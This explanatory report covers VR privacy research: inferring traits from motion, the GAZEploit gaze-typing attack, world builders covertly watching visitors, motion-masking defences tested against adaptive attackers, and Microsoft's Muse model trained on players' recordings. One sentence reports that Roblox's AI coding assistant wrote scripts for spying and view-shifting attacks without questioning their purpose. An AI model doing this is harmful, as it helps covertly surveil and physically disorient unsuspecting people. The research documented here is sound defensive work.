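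The participants were also unusual. BeatLeader users are keen enough to compete on a leaderboard, and the respondents chose to answer a long personal survey. More than 80 per cent were male, and only 17 of the 585 in the paper's age breakdown were 50 or older. Nair and colleagues say the sample resembles current VR users fairly well, but they do not know whether the results extend to beginners or to other games.

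### When most of the flags are wrong

Nair and colleagues tested their models on equal numbers of people with and without each trait, but real populations are rarely so balanced. Suppose that 5 per cent of users have a certain health condition and that a model has 80 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity. The sensitivity means that it flags 80 per cent of the people who have the condition. The specificity means that it clears 80 per cent of those who do not and wrongly flags the other 20 per cent, which is its false positive rate.

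Among 10,000 users, 500 have the condition, and the model flags 400 of them. It also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 who do not have it. The share of flags that are correct is

400 ÷ (400 + 1,900) = 0.174,

or about 17 per cent. More than four out of five flagged users do not have the condition, and the model has missed another 100 who do.

This hypothetical model is much better than the one Nair and colleagues built for mental health conditions. If sensitivity and specificity were both 63 per cent, about 8 per cent of flagged users would have the condition, compared with 5 per cent of users picked at random.

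A model that is useless for diagnosis can still be useful for advertising. In the flagged group, 17 per cent of people have the condition, about three and a half times the normal rate, which might be plenty for a company selling a treatment. The company loses little by showing an advert to the wrong person, but an insurer or employer who used the same list would do far more damage.

### Harm from true and false inferences

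For the 400 people whom the model flags correctly, the harm is that it exposes a condition they may have kept from their employer, family or the people they play with. Every question in the *Beat Saber* survey was optional, but a trained model can infer an answer for someone who would have declined to give one. Jarin and colleagues warn that harassers could target people for a gender or ethnicity that they had chosen not to show through their avatar. They also describe how an advertiser who inferred that a user was afraid of heights could put that user through a virtual fall from a building.

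The 1,900 people it wrongly flags could face unfair treatment, such as a higher price or a refusal, because of a condition they do not have. They would probably never learn the reason. If they did, they might have to show the company their medical history to correct the error, revealing private information that the inference had not.

More accurate inferences reduce the harm from mistakes but increase the harm from being singled out. A company could make fewer mistakes about disabled players by collecting more data on their movements and medical details, but it would then be better at picking them out. Greater accuracy also doesn't settle whether the company should make the inference at all.

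### What is known about commercial use

The three experiments show what is technically possible, but they are not evidence that any company predicts its users' health or income from how they move.

Jarin and colleagues examined the stated data practices of 20 popular apps on Meta's store and SteamVR. Some developers said they collect data for advertising and share it with third parties. The developers of the shooter *Pavlov VR* said they use collected data for marketing, and the developers of *Shuttle Commander* said they use it only for their own marketing. These statements do not show that anyone has trained a model on head and hand movements.

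Meta's guide for VR advertisers lists age, gender, location and activity on Meta's services among the criteria they can use to target people. Meta can obtain much of this information from accounts and ordinary usage records, without analysing motion. Nair and colleagues point out that headset makers have sold hardware at a loss and that some have deep roots in advertising. This gives the companies a motive to profit from motion data later, but it is not evidence that they do so.

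The closest documented practice is the Roblox age check, which infers age from patterns of play, but not from the headset movements that these experiments studied. If a VR company started profiling people by their movements, users would find it hard to detect, because the headset would send the same data as before and the analysis could take place entirely on the company's servers.

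## What other users and world builders can learn from an avatar

A company can analyse movement data on its own servers, but other people in a virtual world can learn a lot from an avatar without access to those servers. They can record the avatar with ordinary screen-capture software, and on platforms such as Roblox they can also build the world it visits. Neither method requires stealing data, and both work even if the company running the platform is entirely honest.

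### Typing by eye on the Vision Pro

Wearers of Apple's Vision Pro can type with their gaze on a virtual keyboard that only the operating system can run. Apps receive none of the eye data, but in video calls the headset shows other people a Persona, a lifelike avatar whose eyes move with the wearer's. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) showed in *GAZEploit* that someone watching the Persona could work out what the wearer was typing.

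Eye movements during gaze typing reveal the text because the user, unlike a touch typist, has to look at each key before choosing it. The gaze jumps to a key, rests there and jumps to the next one. Since the keyboard has a standard layout, the pattern of jumps and rests narrows down which keys the user chose.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 30 people, using video recorded in Zoom meetings. Their software needed no earlier samples of a person's typing. For messages, its first guess at a typed character was right 38.7 per cent of the time, and one of its first five guesses was right 92.1 per cent of the time. For passwords, the figures were 34.6 and 77.0 per cent.

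These figures are for single characters, and recovering a whole password is much harder. The passwords averaged about 12 characters. If each character independently had a 77 per cent chance of being among the first five guesses, the chance that all 12 were would be

0.77<sup>12</sup> = 0.043,

or about 4 per cent. Wang and colleagues calculate that the method cuts a 12-character password down to about 240 million possibilities, which a computer can search quickly, but this holds only for those few passwords. In practice the errors probably cluster, so that some people are much easier to read than others. For six-digit passcodes, the software got the whole code right on its first attempt 8.3 per cent of the time, and within 32 attempts 25 per cent of the time. A random guess would be right once in a million.

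As with *Beat Saber*, accuracy improved as people practised, rising by around 10 per cent over the first few sentences they typed, probably because their eye movements became more regular. The wearer's only warning that an app was using the Persona was a small green dot, which another window could cover.

MacRumors (2024) reports that the researchers told Apple about the problem in April 2024. Apple (2024) fixed it in visionOS 1.3, released on 29 July, and added the flaw to its public security notes on 5 September. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10. Wang and colleagues had suggested hiding the Persona while people enter passwords and passcodes. Apple went further and suspended it whenever the virtual keyboard is active, which also protects messages. Other people on the call may still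 be able to tell that the wearer is typing, but they can no longer work out what from the Persona's eyes.

### What world builders can see and hear

On many platforms, ordinary users can build worlds for others to visit. Roblox has about 3.5 million builders and 150 million daily users. Builders usually need only an account, though VRChat requires some activity on the platform before they can publish a public world. In *Omniscience for the Masses*, Mengascini, Aurelio and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25 platforms that support user-built worlds. They then tested five of them: Roblox, VRChat, Meta's Horizon Worlds, and two smaller services, Spatial and Frame. They created three accounts on each platform, one for the builder and two for visitors.

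All five platforms gave the builder's program the position and orientation of every visitor's avatar, along with a username or other identifier. The program could run for as long as the world was open. The researchers used only the official building tools and exploited no software flaws. The table shows some of what they did.

| What the builder could do | Roblox | VRChat | Spatial | Horizon Worlds | Frame |
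|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear conversations from any distance | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Watch several places through hidden cameras | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Look around without their avatar being there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Build walls that only they can see through | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silence a speaker and talk in their place | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
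| Log visitors' movements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until Frame withdrew scripting |

The visitors noticed nothing unusual. A closed door and a voice that fades with distance suggest privacy, and Mengascini and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more about themselves in enclosed virtual spaces. But these features only affect what visitors see and hear, and the builder can make an exception for one account.

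The researchers also reproduced five attacks that, in earlier studies, had required more skill, a software flaw or a developer's privileges. They logged which users spent time near each other and gradually shifted a visitor's view or position, which could make someone wearing a headset drift across their real room. Roblox's own AI coding assistant wrote the scripts for several of these attacks from a short prompt, in a few attempts, without questioning their purpose.

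Mengascini and colleagues collected head and hand movements but did not test how accurately these could identify someone, or measure how often real builders spy on visitors. Identification should work best within a single world, where visitors do similar things each time.

The researchers found few effective safeguards. Frame asked visitors for consent before giving a builder their email address, but the builder could get the address another way without triggering the request. According to the Horizon Worlds editor, visitors would be notified if a builder turned on the power to move them, but no notice appeared. The platforms' published review rules mostly concern visible content, such as violence. No platform intervened during the experiments, but that is weak evidence about how well they review worlds, because the researchers kept their own worlds private or unlisted to avoid harming real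 users.

Roblox replied that the findings did not count as a security vulnerability under its criteria. Meta replied that there was no security or privacy issue, because a builder learns only what they could learn by being near the visitor in the world. The other three platforms did not respond.

Meta has a point, since somebody standing next to an avatar can see and hear much of what a hidden observer can. But people can see that person and move away or stop talking, which they cannot do if they don't know they are being observed. A program can also log every visitor at once, all day. Other communication services set a stricter standard. A Zoom host, for example, can enter a breakout room only as a visible participant.

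### A new avatar with the same movements

Swapping a robot avatar for a rabbit changes the figure but not the head and hand measurements that move it. The new avatar may have different proportions, which can hide the user's height, but the timing of a nod and the way the hands move during speech carry over. (An avatar controlled from a phone or keyboard does not reproduce body movement, though a builder can still log where it goes and when.)

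Changing a username protects a visitor even less. Roblox gives builders each visitor's user ID, which stays the same when the name changes, so a visitor who doesn't want a builder to recognise them needs a new account. Even then, a headset user would still move in the same way, which could identify them.

A user with no building tools can still film another user's avatar. *Security and Privacy in Virtual Reality* (2022), a literature survey, describes an experiment called ReAvatar, in which an observer in VRChat matched avatars to known people by how they moved. The matching was 89.6 per cent accurate, but the experiment involved only six avatars and five users, so it shows little more than that the method can work. The observer does not have to trick anyone into performing a special task. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* used group discussions,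 which it notes are very common in social VR.

Video is a poorer source of motion data than the headset's own measurements. In *MoSign*, Che, Carr and colleagues (2026) hid a faint signal in an avatar's movements and found that standard software for recovering poses from video lost it. The fine detail of someone's movements may be lost in the same way. But Miller and colleagues found that people could still be identified after their motion data was degraded in various ways. The large identification studies used tracking data, so it is less certain how well a model could identify people from video of thousands of avatars.

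People who join a virtual world to be anonymous have the most to lose. Suppose someone joins an addiction support group in VRChat with a new account and avatar. A colleague who has recordings of this person from ordinary evenings on VRChat could try to identify them by comparing those recordings with one of the group. This would be much harder with recordings from another kind of app, because identification across apps is still weak. Using a different app for the support group would probably protect this person better than a new avatar. In practice, though, the colleague might recognise their voice first.

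Identifying the person behind an avatar can also protect people. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) describes a model that recognises who is driving an avatar from small facial movements, whatever face the avatar shows. The model could reveal that a stranger is animating somebody else's likeness. However, users whose movements no longer identify them lose a way to prove to a friend that they are the same person as yesterday. Che and colleagues designed their hidden signal to address this problem. The user shares a secret key with the friend, who can then verify the user while everyone else sees ordinary movement.

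### Who is accountable when the observer is a user

Someone who records an avatar to identify its user is responsible for doing so, but this is little help to the victim, who may never learn that the recording exists.

Builders are easier to trace, because their worlds run under an account on the platform. The terms of Meta, Roblox and VRChat forbid builders to collect certain identifying data, and Roblox also forbids profiling. According to Mengascini and colleagues, the platforms seem to rely mainly on these terms and on acting after a violation, while their tools still allow what the terms prohibit. Somebody has to notice a violation before the platform can act, and visitors cannot see the builder's program.

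Platform rules may also be poorly suited to this kind of harm. Ananny (2026), in *Homogenising harm across realities*, compared the community guidelines of Horizon Worlds, VRChat, Roblox and the avatar app Zepeto with Meta's social media standards and found them very similar. Ananny argues that harms involving the body fall outside frameworks designed for text, images and video. A moderator looking for offensive content might find nothing wrong with a world that secretly records its visitors.

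The platform should bear most of the responsibility for preventing covert observation, because it decides what the building tools expose, can inspect the programs, and can change the rules for every world at once. Wang and colleagues similarly hold the headset maker fundamentally responsible, because app developers treated the Persona as an ordinary camera and overlooked the eye data it carried. Apple fixed the problem about three months after hearing of it, whereas Roblox and Meta did not accept that they had a problem. But Apple only had to pause one feature for short periods, while Roblox and Meta would have to restrict tools that many harmless worlds depend on.

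### Giving builders only what a feature needs

Builders have good reasons to want detailed data. A game needs a player's position to tell whether a ball hit them, and a sword fight needs the position of their hands. Gaze data lets avatars make eye contact and users select things by looking at them. Cameras provide replays and spectator screens, audio controls allow stage microphones and team radios, and user IDs let a game save each player's progress. Because harmless worlds use the same components as worlds that spy on users, a platform can't detect spying just by checking whether a world contains a camera or keeps a log.

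Asking visitors for permission has limits too. Headset permissions apply to the whole app, so a visitor who grants them does not learn what one builder's world will do with the data. If every world that used a camera or logged movement had to ask, visitors would see so many requests that they would stop reading them.

A more promising remedy is for the platform to pass on only what a feature needs. Apple already does this with gaze, since an app learns which button a person chose but not what they looked at before. The same approach could work for builders:

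- A door could receive a signal that somebody is nearby, without receiving their head and hand movements.
- A leaderboard could use an ID that works only in that world, so that two builders could not compare their visitor lists.
- The platform could run replay cameras itself and show visitors where they are.

A sword-fighting game would still need hand movements, but perhaps only during the fight.

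Mengascini and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which platforms set limits on observation that builders cannot override. They acknowledge that this would restrict what builders can create. Builders with unusual ideas would have to wait for the platform to support them, and the platform would still hold all the raw data. Restricting builders' access also would not stop another visitor from filming. To protect users from that, the software would have to alter their movements before other people's devices receive them.

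## Masking movement before others receive it

Software that masks movement works like a real-time voice changer, which disguises the speaker but keeps the words. The software has to alter each frame as it arrives, without knowing what the user will do next, and do so quickly, because even a slight delay can make a headset wearer feel sick. An attacker, however, can record a whole session and analyse it for as long as they like.

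### Adding noise to height and reach

*Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song, 2022) introduces MetaGuard, a free plug-in for VR apps on desktop computers that works like a web browser's incognito mode. Users choose which traits to disguise, including height, wingspan, room size and voice pitch, and set a slider to low, medium or high privacy.

When a session starts, MetaGuard measures the user's height, adds a random amount to it, and scales the headset's vertical position to match. If the user is 1.70 metres tall and the false height is 1.80, it multiplies every reading by 1.80 ÷ 1.70. The user appears at 1.80 metres when standing, and a crouch at 0.85 metres appears at 0.90. Adding 10 centimetres to every reading instead would reveal the offset if the user lay on the floor, because they would appear to float 10 centimetres above it. MetaGuard scales arm movements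 in a similar way, so hands that touch in the room also touch in the virtual world.

The size of the random amount comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a released value can reveal about one person. The limit depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Let M be the procedure that turns a true height into a false one. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two true heights *a* and *b* in the permitted range and any set S of false heights,

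Pr[M(*a*) is in S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(*b*) is in S].

Any false height can be at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely under one true height as under another, which limits how strongly it can favour one true height over another. The limit is about 2.7 to 1 if ε is 1, 20 to 1 if ε is 3, and 148 to 1 if ε is 5. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

The usual way to meet this limit is to draw noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The rule for its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is

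scale = range ÷ ε.

For a height range of 0.6 metres and an epsilon of 3, the scale is 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2 metres. The rule works because the chance of producing a false height near a given value shrinks by a factor of e for every 0.2 metres between that value and the true height. Two true heights in the range are at most 0.6 metres apart, or three steps of 0.2 metres, so their chances of producing a false height near the same value differ by at most a factor of e<sup>3</sup>.

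MetaGuard uses a narrower height range, 1.496 to 1.826 metres, and a bounded version of the Laplace method. This version redraws any result outside the range and adjusts the noise to preserve the privacy guarantee. The basic rule gives a noise scale of about 7 centimetres at the low setting (ε = 5), 11 at medium (ε = 3) and 33 at high (ε = 1). In tests on recordings of 30 people, without protection, an attacker could estimate the height of 70 per cent of them to within 5 centimetres. This fell to 45 per cent at the medium setting and 33 per cent at high.

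MetaGuard treats anyone outside its range as if they were at the nearest limit. A wheelchair user whose headset is 1.2 metres above the floor would appear at least 30 centimetres higher than they are. This would hide the wheelchair fairly well, but distort the user's movements far more than those of someone of average height.

### Why repeated noise leaks

MetaGuard keeps the same false height throughout a session and, by default, draws a new one for the next, so that an observer cannot recognise the user by an unchanging false height. But each new draw also reveals a little more about the true height, because averaging the false heights tends to cancel out their random errors.

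Suppose an observer sees the same account in 100 sessions, with the scale of 0.2 metres from the example above. The standard deviation of one Laplace draw is √2 times the scale, or about 0.28 metres. The standard deviation of the average of 100 draws is

0.28 ÷ √100 = 0.028 metres,

so the observer can typically work out the true height to within about 3 centimetres. (Keeping the noise within bounds would skew the average, but an observer who knew the settings could correct for this.) In differential privacy, this loss appears as a simple sum. The epsilons of separate releases add up, so 100 sessions at 3 give a total of 300, which is no meaningful limit at all.

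The default therefore works only if observers cannot tell that the sessions belong to the same person. That is a poor assumption for someone who always uses one account, particularly on Roblox, where world builders receive a permanent user ID. MetaGuard also lets users keep one false height indefinitely. Further sessions then reveal nothing more about the true height, but observers can use the false one to help recognise the user. Keeping the same false height makes sense for someone with a single named account, but someone who changes accounts to avoid recognition is better served by generating a new one.

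Epsilons also add up across traits. MetaGuard adds random noise to eight traits, and at the medium setting their epsilons total nearly 14. Since e<sup>14</sup> is about 1.2 million, the combined guarantee allows an observer to favour one complete set of measurements over another by odds of about a million to one. This is a worst case, and the real leak is probably much smaller, but the formal guarantee for the person as a whole is weak.

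Nair and colleagues then replayed recordings from earlier identification studies through MetaGuard. For the 55,541 *Beat Saber* players, identification accuracy fell from 94.3 per cent to 15.6 at the low setting, 6.1 at medium and 2.2 at high. For the 511 people who had watched 360-degree videos, it fell from 95 per cent to 81.1, 45.3 and 26.5 at the same settings. These results made MetaGuard look like a strong defence, at least in *Beat Saber*.

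### Attackers who know about the protection

An unaware attacker trains a model on ordinary recordings and applies it to protected ones without knowing they are protected. An adaptive attacker knows which protection is in use and trains a model to defeat it, usually using protected recordings. Any widely used protection will face adaptive attackers, because attackers can download the software too.

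Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, tested MetaGuard against both. They first built a stronger identification model, a neural network that learns its own way of summarising each second of movement, and trained it on more than three hours of play from each of 500 people. Given 30 seconds of new play, it identified the right person 98.1 per cent of the time. Given only one number per frame, for how far the left hand was rotated, it was still right 84.2 per cent of the time.

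This is a serious problem for MetaGuard, which disguises body measurements but not rotations. In a further test with 1,000 players, the new model identified 96.5 per cent of them when they had no protection. With MetaGuard on, an attacker using this model identified 81.3 per cent if unaware of the protection and 96.3 per cent if the model was adapted to it. The adapted model had learned to ignore the noisy measurements and use the rest of the data. MetaGuard's guarantee for height still held, but the attacker could identify players without knowing their height.

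### Changing the player and keeping the action

Nair and colleagues propose an alternative called deep motion masking, which alters all 21 numbers in each frame. It tries to separate what a player is doing from how they do it, and to change only how they do it.

They first trained two neural networks to compare pairs of 30-second recordings. One predicted whether two different people were playing the same *Beat Saber* level, with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The other predicted whether recordings from two different levels came from the same person, with 92.8 per cent accuracy. Together, the networks measure how similar two recordings are in action and in identity.

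Nair and colleagues then used both measures to train a third network, the anonymiser, which produces the altered movement. It receives the original movement and 32 random numbers, which the software draws at the start of a session and keeps until the end. Training pushes the anonymiser towards three goals:

- The altered movement should show the same action as the original.
- Two recordings of a player should still look like one person if the random numbers are the same.
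- They should look like two different people if the random numbers differ.

The player therefore keeps one false identity throughout a session and gets a new one in the next. The anonymiser uses only the past second of movement, so it can run live.

The anonymiser's output is jittery, so a fourth network, the normaliser, smooths it. Nair and colleagues trained the normaliser to turn altered recordings back into the originals without giving it the random numbers. It can therefore remove flaws that all altered recordings share, but cannot fully restore an individual's style. Together, the anonymiser and normaliser add less than a millisecond of delay.

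The table shows how often three attack models identified the right person among the same 1,000 players. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, and the original *Beat Saber* identification study used LightGBM.

| Attack model | No protection | MetaGuard, unaware | MetaGuard, adaptive | Deep motion masking, unaware | Deep motion masking, adaptive |
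|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.3% | 57.4% | 79.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| LightGBM | 91.0% | 67.0% | 84.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| New neural network | 96.5% | 81.3% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

Deep motion masking did far better than MetaGuard against every model. The 0.1 per cent in the last row probably overstates its protection, and the 3.5 per cent for LightGBM is a safer guide. The anonymiser learned to defeat an identity network with the same basic design as the attack model in that row, so Nair and colleagues think it is particularly effective against that kind of network.

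The adaptive attacker in this test also trained on only one masked session per player, with a single false identity for each, and then had to recognise the same players under new identities. A more determined attacker could take a player's original recordings from a leaderboard, run them through the published software with hundreds of different random numbers, and train a model on whatever stays the same. Nair and colleagues did not test this attack, but *Beat Saber* players would be natural targets because their original recordings are already public.

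The method also has no mathematical guarantee, and Nair and colleagues trained and tested it only on *Beat Saber*, so it may not work in a social world or a shooter. They expect that hiding identity will also obscure personal traits, but they did not measure this. Preserving a player's actions could also preserve some disclosures. In the escape room designed to extract personal facts, a player's failure to solve the colour-vision puzzle would still be visible.

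### Weak tests of protection

In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) put their own protective software, which alters recordings of the whole body, through a harder test. Their adaptive attacker can run labelled originals through the finished software to produce training data. With 40 people in the test, guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. A standard model trained on unprotected recordings identified the person in 10.4 per cent of protected clips. The same type of model identified 43.4 per cent after retraining on protected clips, and the strongest adaptive attacker identified 49.3 per cent.

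The choice of attacker can greatly affect how well masking appears to work. If Carr and colleagues had tested only the unaware attacker, MIRAGE would have seemed to hide about nine people in ten. They conclude that it reduces identity leakage but "does not anonymize". Their results are not directly comparable with those for deep motion masking, because the recordings, the number of people and the attackers all differ.

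Many researchers test defences only against unaware attackers, which is the easier test. Of the 50 papers on defences in their review, Ibragimov and colleagues found that 26 did this, 11 tested only against adaptive attackers, and five tested against both, which leaves eight that tested against neither. A low identification rate in one of the 26 papers may mean that the protection works, or just that the attacker used the wrong training data.

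Another weakness is that many of the tests were small. The median evaluation had 61 participants, though the largest had 56,082. If a protection leaves 5 per cent of users identifiable among 61 people, that result does not show how many would be identifiable among thousands. A larger pool normally makes identification harder, but larger datasets also let attackers train better models, as happened with MetaGuard.

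Forty-two of the 50 papers tried to prevent users from being recognised, while only six dealt with demographic traits and six with health. There is therefore much less evidence to guide a user who wants to stop an app from inferring their age.

### Leaving one signal exposed

Masking one of a headset's signals may achieve little if the others still identify the user. Using data from 38 people, Aziz and Komogortsev (2024) found in *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* that an attacker can get around masked gaze data by using unmasked body movements. Even when both signals were masked separately, enough information could remain to identify people. An app could therefore protect eye-tracking data as advertised and still leave its users identifiable.

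*Toward Multimodal Privacy in XR* (Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) looked for more effective combinations of four ways of masking gaze and ten ways of masking head and hand movement, including deep motion masking. It tested them on datasets of up to 407 people. Some pairs added little protection. The best reduced identification from 80.3 to 26.3 per cent in casual apps and from 84.8 to 26.1 per cent in competitive games, so the model still identified about a quarter of users.

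To decide whether a method was usable, they applied limits from earlier research, which allowed an average error of up to 21 centimetres for head and hand positions and 2 degrees for gaze. In competitive games they also considered delay. The 21-centimetre limit seems generous, since Nair and colleagues warn that the average error of 6.5 centimetres they measured with deep motion masking may already be too much for telemedicine or competitive e-sports.

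### What users will accept

Masking only helps if people leave it on, and it can make an avatar shaky, slow or inaccurate. Some methods also delay the signal. Kalεido, a gaze protection with a formal privacy guarantee, adds 80 milliseconds of delay every 2.3 seconds, and delays above 15 to 20 milliseconds can cause discomfort or motion sickness. MetaGuard's option for hiding which hand a user favours sometimes shows the user a mirror image of the virtual world, with all the writing backwards.

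MetaGuard had no user study. The researchers, who included one novice and one expert, chose its settings by trying three apps themselves. To test deep motion masking, Nair and colleagues asked 182 people, mostly experienced *Beat Saber* players, to pick out any recordings that software had altered from sets of four. People noticed MetaGuard's changes almost three times as often as those made by deep motion masking. In the control sets, they wrongly picked an untouched recording 18 per cent of the time, and they spotted deep motion masking only slightly more often than that.

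Machines detect masking much more reliably than people do. A classifier could tell masked recordings from real ones with almost 100 per cent accuracy. If only a few people in a virtual world used the mask, an observer could single them out as people with something to hide, even without knowing who they were.

The participants also only watched recordings. To estimate the effect on play, Nair and colleagues ran 1,000 masked recordings through a simulator of the game. Masking changed the angle of each swing by about 4 or 5 degrees and the score by an average of 0.7 per cent. These changes would hardly bother a casual player, but they could reorder the top of a leaderboard.

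People who use a protection while they play may react differently from people who watch a recording of it. According to Ibragimov and colleagues' review, 30 of the 50 defence papers concern protections that work during live use or act on the body or the sensors, but only ten of those 30 included a user study. Most of the others measured how much the altered movement differed from the original or how well it still served its purpose. Wilson, Ibragimov and colleagues argue in *Privacy-Preserving Gaze Data Streaming in Immersive Interactive Virtual Reality* that error measurements are not enough for interactive VR. In their study of 18 people, increasing random noise harmed usability more than increasing smoothing, which averages out sudden movements.

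In *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (September 2026), Ibragimov and Ragan tested the link between error and acceptance more directly. They showed 286 people *Beat Saber* recordings altered by random noise, smoothing or a lower frame rate. Each person saw one method at five strengths, with average errors from 1 to 11 centimetres, and rated how willing they would be to use it.

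The size of the error explained only 0.8 per cent of the variation in each person's willingness to consider using the system, while ratings of accuracy, timing, privacy risk and trust together explained 37.5 per cent. Some of that difference probably comes from the questionnaire itself, since people who say they would feel confident relying on a system are likely to say they would consider using it. Even so, physical error explained very little, which suggests that designers could make larger changes, and so protect people better, if they chose changes that viewers do not mind.

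Novice VR users were more accepting than experienced ones, who may notice flaws more easily. People with considerable experience of VR privacy tools were more accepting than those with little or none. The participants came from university computer science courses and had a median age of 20, so they may not represent the people who most need protection, such as someone hiding from a stalker. They also watched somebody else's recordings instead of playing with the protection on.

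Ibragimov and Ragan suggest that a leaderboard could check a score against the original recording, let the player preview several masked versions, and publish only the one the player chooses. This would not affect play and would suit *Beat Saber* well. However, players would have to trust the leaderboard with their originals, and the masking would not change recordings that other people have already downloaded or models they have trained on them.

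### The device maker still sees the original

Software can only mask movements that the headset has already measured. MetaGuard works inside the app, so it protects users from game servers and other players, but the app's developer can still obtain the original data. A version built into the headset's software could protect users from developers too. In either case, the headset's manufacturer would still have access to the original data.

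Users of desktop VR can install a plug-in like MetaGuard themselves, because they can modify their apps. Nair and colleagues note that users cannot do this with mobile apps, and that headset makers, who control the device software, currently have little incentive to add such protections. Users who cannot modify their apps would depend on the developer or headset maker to mask their movement data. Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues released a toolkit that makes this easier for developers by masking data on the headset before an app sends it out.

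A fitness app could count squats on the headset and send out only the total, much as Apple's headset withholds gaze data from apps. But a social world has to send some movement data so that other users can see avatars move. For tasks that need exact movements, Nair and colleagues suggest sending masked motion to human viewers and handling the precise data separately, perhaps in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that other software cannot read. Users would still have to trust the hardware's maker.

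Only physical protection can keep the original movement data from the device maker, because it works before the sensors measure anything. A user can wear different shoes to change their walk, cover the eye-tracking sensors, or deliberately move in an unfamiliar way. Ibragimov and colleagues found only three papers on such methods among the 50. Covering a sensor disables any feature that depends on it. Moving unnaturally for an hour is tiring, and it is hard to keep up in a fast game, where players have little attention to spare.

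## Microsoft's Muse, a model trained on one game's players

Masking software hides who is playing but tries to preserve how they play, so it doesn't help someone who objects to a model learning from their play. The best-documented model of this kind is Microsoft's Muse, which learned from people playing *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game for two teams of four. Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues described it in *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, published in *Nature* in February 2025.

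Muse can generate video of the game, the controller inputs of an imagined player, or both. The researchers intended it for game designers, who could paste a new opponent into a frame and watch several ways the match might continue.

### From a match to a string of tokens

Ninja Theory, the Microsoft-owned studio that made the game, recorded telemetry from matches between September 2020 and October 2022. Microsoft (2025) explains in a data summary for the model that the images came from replaying this telemetry and rendering the result. A company that keeps only a log of a match can therefore turn it into training images later. Each frame is labelled with the buttons the player was pressing and the positions of the two joysticks.

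The full dataset covers 60,986 matches with up to eight players each, which gives about 500,000 individual recordings, or more than seven years of continuous play. The researchers kept ten frames per second and report about 1.4 billion frames. Seven years at that rate would be closer to 2.2 billion, and they do not explain the difference. They also do not report how many different people played.

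Muse is a transformer, so it works on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A separate network compresses each frame of 300 by 180 pixels into 540 tokens, drawn from 16,384 visual codes that it has learned. The action at that moment becomes another 16 tokens. Twelve of them show whether each button is pressed, and four give the horizontal and vertical positions of the joysticks, rounded to one of 11 values. One moment of play is therefore

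540 + 16 = 556 tokens,

and one second is 5,560. The largest version of Muse can take in only one second at a time.

The tokens alternate between frames and actions, and the model learns to predict the next one. For each token in a recording, the training error is

−log p(actual token, given the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model to bring the average error down.

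Training on this one objective gives the model two skills. It learns to predict the tokens of a frame from the buttons a player has pressed, which makes it a world model, and the tokens of an action from the frame a player sees, which is imitation learning. When a user supplies the button presses, Muse generates only the game's response, which Microsoft Research's *Introducing Muse* calls "world model mode". Otherwise, Muse generates both the player's actions and their results.

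The largest version has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on all seven of the game's maps. The smaller versions, with between 15 million and 894 million parameters, were trained on about a year of play from one map, Skygarden.

### What the researchers tested

Kanervisto and colleagues interviewed 27 people from eight game-development teams about what they would need from such a tool, and chose three tests based on those needs.

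The first was consistency, meaning whether the generated game obeys the rules of the real one. The researchers gave the model the first second of each of 1,024 human recordings, along with the player's later button presses, and compared its video with the original recording. Larger models and more training improved the match, and the largest model could produce coherent play for up to two minutes.

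To measure diversity, the researchers compared 10,000 actions chosen by the model with 10,000 human actions. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of actions would have to shift to match the other. During training, the distance between the models' actions and human actions approached the distance between two random samples of human actions. The largest model did slightly worse than the 894-million-parameter one, perhaps because only 16 of every 556 tokens were actions. Giving errors on actions ten times more weight improved the result.

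The last test measured persistency. The researchers pasted an object or a character into a scene and checked whether, after a second of generated play, it was still there or had left the view plausibly. Between 45 and 58 per cent of the additions persisted when the researchers gave the model one edited frame, and between 85 and 98 per cent when they gave it five.

The diversity test matters most for the players, because it shows that Muse learned how they behaved as a group.

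### Later models and plans

Microsoft has released the weights of two versions of Muse, along with a demonstration program and a small sample of the data. Microsoft's *About Muse* labels the model experimental. Later in 2025, *WHAMM! Real-time world modelling of interactive environments* introduced a faster successor, now called WHAM-RT, which lets people play an imitation of the shooter *Quake II*. It generates more than ten frames a second at twice Muse's resolution. According to Microsoft Research, it needed only one week of carefully curated play, compared with seven years for Muse.

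Xbox also suggested that the technology could make older games playable on new devices. In NYU's *Are AI-generated video games really on the horizon?*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius warns that such simulations generally stop working well in situations very unlike those in the recordings. If Togelius is right, a company that wants a model to cover more situations will need recordings of more kinds of play.

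Microsoft has many players it could record. Gilbert (2026), in *Asha Sharma Announces Xbox Labs To Turn 'Emerging Ideas' Into New Experiences*, quotes the head of Xbox as saying that people spend more than 72 billion hours a year playing its games. The seven years of play used to train Muse come to about 61,000 hours, less than a millionth of that. The quoted announcement does not mention Muse or any plan to train on all this play.

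### Whether players agreed

People can play *Bleeding Edge* only online, and they had to accept an end-user licence agreement when they first logged in. Engadget's *Microsoft trained an AI model on a game no one played* describes a clause in the agreement that allowed Microsoft to record online games. Anyone who objected could avoid being recorded only by not playing.

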